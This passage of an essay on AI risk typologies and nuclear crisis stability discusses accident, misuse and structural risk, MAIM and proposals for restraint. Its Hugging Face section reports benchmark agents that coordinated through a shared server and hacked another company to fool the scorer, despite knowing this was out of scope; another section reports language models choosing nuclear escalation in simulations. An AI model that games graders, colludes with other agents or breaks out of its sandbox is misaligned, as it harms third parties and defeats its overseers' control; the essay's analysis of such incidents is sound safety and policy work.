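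*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. More than 100 experts worked on the report, the second international assessment of AI risk, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it. Systemic risks are the effects of deploying AI widely across society and the economy, and the chapter on them deals with jobs and human autonomy. The term resembles "structural risk" but covers less of what concerned Zwetsloot and Dafoe, as arms races and nuclear stability have no section of their own. The report lists failures among several interacting AI agents under malfunctions, though they could count as structural under DeepMind's definition.

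A typology can also sort risks without regard to cause. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) ranks them by urgency and potential consequences, and allows a risk's rank to change as AI capabilities spread or safeguards improve. This may help a government decide what to do first, but it doesn't indicate whom to restrain or what to repair.

### Two meanings of lost control

Bengio and colleagues classify loss of control as a malfunction risk. They define it as cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The owls of 1985 worried instead that leaders could lose control over events.

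In the sense used in "Hawks, Doves, and Owls", a president could lose control even if every missile did exactly what its crew told it to do. An AI system could escape its operators without any crisis or rival. A hotline to Moscow would help with the problem owls worry about, but it would not stop a program from copying itself to another company's computers.

The two meanings are closer in what Bengio and colleagues call passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose the ability to direct the result. This can happen without any AI system resisting human control, just as people could lose control of a nuclear crisis without any missile acting on its own. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies an accident model from safety-critical engineering to cases ranging from sudden escape to gradual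 disempowerment. It studies people and machines as a combined system, which is also where Bracken looked for sources of failure.

### Does "accident" excuse the developer?

The AI researcher David Krueger thinks the usual vocabulary does harm. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) compared most existential risk from AI to climate change, because almost nobody wants to destroy the world but many people will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves. He argued that calling the result an accident absolves developers who should have known better, while calling it misuse suggests a supervillain. He later added that he objected less to either word than to treating them as the only choices.

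Rohin Shah, later the first author of the DeepMind paper, replied in the comments that people often assign more blame when they call a harm an accident than when they call it structural. For example, people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still hold Boeing responsible. Shah thought "structural" implied that no particular person or company was at fault. Krueger called this a good point but worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers need only be more careful, when competition keeps pushing them to be less careful.

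Shah was right that the word "accident" doesn't excuse anyone by itself. Another commenter, Steven Byrnes, noted that the official inquiry into the Three Mile Island accident assigned plenty of blame. Krueger's worry still applies, because it is about the remedy. If Uber had fired its engineers and changed nothing else, their replacements would have faced the same chief executive and the same competitors.

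Clarke and Whittlestone resolve part of the dispute by arguing that the classes can overlap. In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, they treat structure as a perspective on any risk, so it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. A better question is how far incentives contributed to a particular danger, and how much changing them would help. They count the Uber crash as an accident that also had structural causes. They also describe a purely structural case, in which competent and well-meaning people hand increasing control to AI systems because their companies or armies would otherwise fall behind.

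A commenter on their post suggested borrowing the law's grades of fault. A person may intend a harm, know that it will follow as a side effect, know that it might follow (recklessness), fail to see a risk they should have seen (negligence), or have had no way of foreseeing it, which is an accident in the strict sense. These grades answer Krueger's complaint better than a new name for the whole class would, because they focus on what the developer knew. They are less useful for understanding incentives. The engineers at Uber may have been reckless, but classifying them that way does not explain why recklessness looked attractive to them.

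### The Hugging Face break-in

A case from July 2026 tests all of these schemes. OpenAI was running two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well AI agents can exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened from some 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

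Many of the agents had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible. While looking for a way to cheat, they discovered that they could leave messages for one another on a server that supplied them with software packages. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They did so mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They recognized that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined anyway because they thought it would help the others' research into cheating. OpenAI's technical report describes the aim more simply as finding the solutions.

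In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's terms, the break-in was an accident, since no person meant the agents to attack anyone. *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), likewise attributes it to a malfunction, though such entries do not represent the OECD's official view. The accident label covers the last step and omits what people did earlier. OpenAI reports that it had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and that no model had solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks. During training, the main model had sometimes earned rewards for probing its surroundings in ways nobody intended. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to agents using the server as a message board but advised that there was no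 need to stop the run. On July 5 the company took the compromised server offline, and on July 7 it resumed the tests.

The result of the one-agent test depends on who counts as the agent. No single AI agent made much difference. Other agents had set up a message board about five hours before the one that hosted the attack, and agents in earlier training runs had had the same idea in May. If staff had halted the tests in June and studied the messages, they might well have prevented this attack, but it is harder to say whether they would have reduced the risk in general. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) describes recent incidents with models from both OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic, which suggests that the problem is not limited to one careless team. A structural account still needs evidence, comparable to the evidence from Uber,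 that competition or fear for their jobs led people to keep the tests running.

DeepMind's scheme is clearer here. The agents knew they were exceeding their task, so this was misalignment rather than a mistake. It was probably not structural, although hundreds of agents took part. Greenblatt's summary of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), estimates that one of the two models accounted for roughly 95 percent of the activity, so better alignment of that one system might have been enough. The scheme is weaker on the developer's role. It defines both misuse and misalignment as departures from what the developer intended, and structural risk as harm for which no single agent is at fault, so a well-meaning but careless developer fits none of these three categories.

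Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence ends before December 2025, would class the break-in as a malfunction, but it fits awkwardly under both of their subheadings. Their list of reliability problems includes "undesired collusion between agents", but the category seems too mild for the break-in because it also covers invented legal citations. The break-in also falls short of their definition of loss of control, since OpenAI stopped the tests on July 20 and had isolated the main model by the end of the month. Others set a lower bar for loss of control. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, called the hack a reason "to take loss of control seriously" in Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). IST grades such events by level instead of deciding whether they count as loss of control, and rates this one at Level 2.

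Krueger's dispute has reached a court. OpenAI attributes the agents' behavior to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who sued the company on November 16, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 to the public, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The computer scientist Cal Newport had already blamed negligence in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?*, arguing that the agents did what such systems are designed to do and that "the real issue here was OpenAI's sloppiness."

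OpenAI responded that the suit targets a problem faced by "every major AI lab", as summarized in The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). That response would be expected if the risk were structural, but also from any defendant. It illustrates Shah's point that calling a risk structural can spread the blame until nobody bears much of it. Wijk and colleagues can't settle the matter, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the safeguards, the training and the company's response. But the June 27 alarm makes it hard to call the break-in an accident in the strict legal sense. OpenAI's staff had seen agents using the server to communicate and to reach other parts of the network, even if they had not foreseen an attack on another company.

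In the 1985 scheme, the break-in most resembles an unauthorized act by a country's own forces. Bracken's account of tight coupling also fits it well, because a shared server connected agents that were supposed to be separate, so one agent's discovery could reach hundreds of others within hours. OpenAI concedes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognize the significance of the messages. But Bracken's confidence in the peacetime checks rested on the assumption that errors do not look for gaps, whereas the agents looked for gaps and told one another what they found.

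## Proposals for crisis stability around AI

"Hawks, Doves, and Owls" (1985) argued for more crisis stability, meaning less temptation to strike first. Thomas Schelling had explained around 1960 how two sides that both prefer peace can still end up fighting. In his example, a homeowner with a gun goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each may do so for fear that the other, equally afraid, is about to. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

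A simple model shows how AI could make a government more willing to strike first out of fear of being attacked. Let peace be worth 0 to the government, striking first −60, and suffering the other side's first strike −100. If the government waits and puts the chance of an attack at p, it expects to lose 100p. Striking first brings a certain loss of 60, so it strikes only if p is above 60 percent. Suppose AI helps it find the enemy's mobile missiles and submarines, so that fewer of them would survive to retaliate. If this reduces the loss from striking first to 20, the threshold falls to 20 percent.

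Suppose a puzzling alert leads both governments to put the chance of attack at 25 percent. With the original numbers, both wait, and each can work out that the other will wait, which should calm them. If AI has improved both sides' first strikes, a 25 percent chance is enough reason to strike first. Each can also work out that the other has reached the same conclusion, so its estimate of the chance of attack rises further. Even if only one side has the better AI, the advance can endanger the country that made it, because its rival may expect an attack and strike first.

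A country does better to strike first only when the probability of war exceeds its loss from striking first divided by its loss from being struck first. A country can therefore give its rival more reason to wait by protecting its own forces. If enough of them would survive an attack to raise the rival's loss from striking first to 90, compared with 100 from being struck first, the rival should wait unless it is more than 90 percent sure that war is coming.

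The model leaves out that leaders have to guess these values, that waiting may reveal a false alarm, and that governments can do many things besides strike or wait. A false belief about a rival's AI can have the same effect as a true one. The model also omits tired officers and faulty computers, which were Bracken's main concern. Finally, it fixes the value of peace at 0. A government that expects peace to end in its own subjugation might value it at −70, and would then do better to strike, which is valued at −60, even if it were certain that nobody planned to attack it. This is the motive for preventive war, and it matters most in a race to build powerful AI.

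### AI inside military systems

James Johnson's book *AI and the Bomb* (2023) describes several ways military AI could lead to a war nobody intended. Faster weapons leave leaders less time to decide, which might lead a weaker state to automate its launch decisions. AI trained partly on human data would inherit the biases of the states that built it. An enemy could use AI to attack command systems, and a third party could flood a crisis with convincing fakes, a path to catalytic war in the 1985 book's terms. Johnson also warns that fear of a disarming strike can make a state quick to launch even if no such strike is possible. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) draws on Johnson's book.

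In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026), a political scientist who worked at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, argues that the danger depends mainly on second-strike capability. He argues that a state confident it can retaliate has little reason to put unreliable AI into its nuclear forces. A state that fears losing its leaders or missiles in a sudden attack may accept more errors for a faster response. He suggests that North Korea, or even Pakistan, might be more tempted than the United States. Autocrats have another motive, since a machine will not refuse an order out of hidden opposition to the regime.

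If Horowitz is right, a country that succeeds in using AI to track its rivals' submarines may end up worse off, because the rivals could respond by automating. But he acknowledges that there is hardly any evidence yet about how militaries will use AI in nuclear systems. A secure arsenal also does not prevent every kind of mistake. In one of his own examples, the American Patriot missile system misidentified friendly aircraft in 2003 and its operators trusted it too much, even though the United States had a very secure second strike at the time.

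Psychologists call this excessive trust "automation bias". Horowitz cites experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people monitored a system with or without the help of an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid did worse. They missed events that it failed to flag, and they followed its advice even when their training and fully accurate instruments contradicted it. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a warning of American missiles as a malfunction. An officer who had learned to trust an AI warning system might not have done so.

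Horowitz expects automation bias to be worst early on, when people's confidence in a technology exceeds its performance. After some accidents, people may trust it too little, even though it has improved. That is also a problem, because a good warning system could expose a false alarm sooner and give a president more time. People's expectations match what the technology can do only after they gain experience with it. That experience seems hard to gain with nuclear attack warnings, since there are almost no real attacks to learn from. Developers would have to train the system on simulated ones.

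### What governments have agreed

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. Britain and France have made similar commitments. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues counted such assurances as evidence against automated launches, but doubted that every nuclear power would keep to them. They pointed to Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand" system. By most accounts, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond, it would pass launch authority to local commanders. If so, a person would still fire the missiles, and even Perimeter might satisfy a loosely worded promise of human control.

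Horowitz notes that countries unsure they could retaliate after a nuclear first strike may be the least willing to give up automatic launch, because they worry most about losing their leaders before anyone can respond. The governments most willing to sign a pledge against automatic launch would then be those least likely to use it anyway.

The United States published a broader Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, and sixty countries have endorsed it. Horowitz describes it as a start on shared norms. He also proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, still only a proposal in his 2026 article. It would follow the model of the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the American and Soviet navies notified each other of certain movements and shared information to avoid misunderstandings. Governments would do the same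 for military systems that use machine learning, so that a drone's mistake would be less likely to look like an attack.

In the model, such an agreement would reduce p, each side's estimate of the probability that an attack is coming, without changing the losses from a first strike. It would probably reduce p less for AI than for ships, because observers can see a destroyer turn but not how much autonomy a drone has, and it is hard to prove that a software failure was an accident. Horowitz thinks the agreement would work best in peacetime, and that even the original naval agreement reduced the risk only mildly.

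Miles Brundage proposes similar confidence-building measures for AI development in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Governments or companies would give notice before releasing a major model, visit each other's laboratories and do joint research on safety. Such notice would have been useful to a Soviet observer during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, when the US Air Force test-fired a missile from Vandenberg. Brundage wants these arrangements in place before a crisis, and notes that the superpowers set up a nuclear hotline only after the one over Cuba.

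### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers at King's College London tested how large language models behave in simulated international crises. According to *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026), the models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time." A February 2026 New York Post headline called them bloodthirsty and more willing than humans to start a nuclear war. The commentary accepts the headline as accurate but argues that the fear of AI launching weapons distracts from more realistic threats.

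The 95 percent figure is a poor estimate of how often the same models would recommend nuclear use in a real crisis, because nobody dies in a simulation. No government has announced plans to give a language model launch authority, but the result is still worrying if officials use such models for advice. The people in Skitka's experiments had full control over their decisions and followed bad advice anyway. The Biden-Xi statement covers who decides to use nuclear weapons, but it would not stop a president from relying on a summary, a forecast or a list of options written by a model biased toward escalation.

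### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

A crisis could also start over AI development itself. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) considers this possibility. It was written by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google CEO Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then headed the data company Scale AI. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and argue that no great power could safely let a rival build it alone. A rival that lost control of the system would endanger everyone, while one that kept control could dominate all other states. Other states would therefore disable the project before it succeeded.

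Their proposal, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), is to turn this temptation into a deterrent. If both governments know that a bid for dominance will provoke sabotage, neither should make one. The threatened responses escalate from spying and covert sabotage of training runs to open cyberattacks, and then to physical attacks on data centers. To keep the standoff stable, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend making this escalation ladder clear in advance, building data centers far from cities, and letting rivals see some of the work inside them. A government could then answer a dangerous project with a small attack without its rival mistaking the attack for the start of a larger war.

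Three researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, replied that the threat is not credible. One of them, Michael Mazarr, restates the case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war, and that there is no obvious point at which to attack. Brundage's chapter supports him on intelligence. Outsiders can estimate how much computing power a country has, but they are unlikely to be able to tell whether its use is civilian or military.

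Mazarr also thinks the doctrine would be dangerous. Each side would watch the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia", and the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror." This is compatible with his first objection, that nobody would believe the threat. Sabotage has to look likely to work to deter a project, but a government might panic over a small chance of it.

His strongest point is that, unlike mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff it is named after, MAIM depends on each side being able and willing to strike first. Nuclear deterrence was stable to the extent that neither side could gain by striking first, because both could retaliate afterward. In the terms of the model, MAIM tries to prevent war by keeping first strikes effective, although they would target data centers rather than missiles.

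AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* defends MAIM against the RAND researchers, who called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive." It argues that the threat is self-defense, since the state seeking total dominance is the one upsetting the balance. It adds that cyber commands already routinely prepare attacks on rivals' technology. That makes the lower rungs of the escalation ladder believable, but it does not show that cyberattacks alone could stop a determined government, which would have strong reasons to back up its work and spread it over more sites.

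Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something apparently harmless. But they think a government might take the risk if it saw the rival's AI rapidly improving itself, much as Washington risked nuclear war over Cuba.

### Would AI undo nuclear deterrence?

Much of the case for sabotage depends on the assumption that a lead in AI could make a rival's nuclear weapons useless. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon doubts this, arguing that countermeasures could keep a nuclear arsenal from being found and destroyed, and that even a superintelligent system would struggle to overcome them.

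One reason, in Horowitz's account of mobile missiles, is that a launcher has moved by the time an attacker can pass on its position and send a weapon. The attacker must also hit every launcher at about the same moment. If a country has 100 launchers and AI gives its enemy a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is only about 37 percent (0.99¹⁰⁰), assuming the attempts succeed or fail independently. The attacker would more likely than not face retaliation from at least one surviving launcher. A single cause that disabled many launchers together, such as an intrusion into the command network, would considerably improve the attacker's chances, so the defender's communications matter as much as its missiles.

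Fearon also asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that people cannot currently conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. This is fair, but it gives no reason to expect the particular breakthrough that would disarm a nuclear power. Their better answer is that a government may still attack if it wrongly believes its deterrent is about to fail. So even if Fearon is right about the technology, war could follow if leaders in Beijing or Washington disagree with him.

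### Resilience and restraint

If the danger comes from fear of falling behind, a government can try to make falling behind less frightening. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also at RAND, propose this in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an enemy's new AI-enabled weapons. The aim is to avoid disaster however the race to AGI turns out, rather than to win the race or slow it down. The name presumably comes from nuclear strategy, in which a force that can "ride out" an attack does not have to fire early.

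Mazarr calls his alternative "Resilient Equilibrium." The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs. The United States would also watch foreign AI closely, keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind, and strengthen its infrastructure against AI-enabled attacks. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, with no single moment at which a rival must act or lose everything. His plan would help less if progress were sudden. Rendall and colleagues suggest that the early stages of self-reinforcing progress may already be visible in how much AI development relies on AI coding agents. Mazarr recognizes that some leaders may expect a sudden shift, and hopes resilience would keep them from panicking.

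*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) looks for ways the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It could make public commitments that would be embarrassing to break, or write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications for its AI models. But a government planning to dominate could do the same. If it would lose 10 by breaking its word and gain 100 from dominance, it will promise restraint, wait until it has the advantage, and then break the promise. Its rivals therefore learn nothing from the promise. Leaders also change, and their successors may want different things.

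Patell and Guest think restraint is more promising if rivals are uncertain. Suppose Chinese leaders assign a 50 percent chance to each of three steps: that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, that the United States would then get it first, and that the United States would then use it to destroy their state. The combined risk is 12.5 percent. A signal that halved the last probability would lower the total to about 6 percent. If those leaders would start a preventive war only above 10 percent, a partly convincing promise of restraint would be enough to prevent it.

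Rendall and colleagues argue that a country racing to superintelligence might lose to its rival, provoke a war, or lose control over the AI it builds, and that the third would endanger everyone. They see little sign that China is racing at present and worry that American talk of a race will start one. Because no government benefits when its rival loses control of an AI, they recommend that countries work together on AI safety and share what they learn, as the United States did when it told the Soviet Union about its electronic locks for nuclear weapons. The comparison is imperfect because AI safety research, unlike a lock on a warhead, can make the technology more powerful. Alignment techniques can also help people who misuse AI, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, two of Rendall's coauthors, had argued.

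### Hawkish, dovish and owlish proposals

These writers do not classify their proposals as hawkish, dovish, or owlish, so the labels here are interpretations. MAIM is mostly hawkish because it relies on the threat of force, although it is also meant to prevent loss of control over AI. Allison, one of the 1985 book's editors, has also taken a hawkish line on AI, writing that "the United States can compete—and win." The restraint Patell and Guest propose is dovish, since it tries to remove a rival's reason to feel threatened. Rendall and colleagues' warning that the United States could provoke the race it fears is also dovish, though their plan for shared safety research is more owlish. The human-control promises and the Autonomous Incidents Agreement are the most owlish because they address mistakes that neither side wants.

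The rideout strategy is both hawkish and owlish. Protecting data centers strengthens a country against attack and gives its leaders time to find out what has happened. Mazarr's plan combines hawkish continued investment, a dovish promise not to attack, and owlish improvements to intelligence and resilience. But its parts can conflict. He wants the United States to be open about its intentions, and also to hide and disperse parts of its AI infrastructure so that nobody can destroy them. Hiding data centers would make it hard for a rival to check what they are used for.
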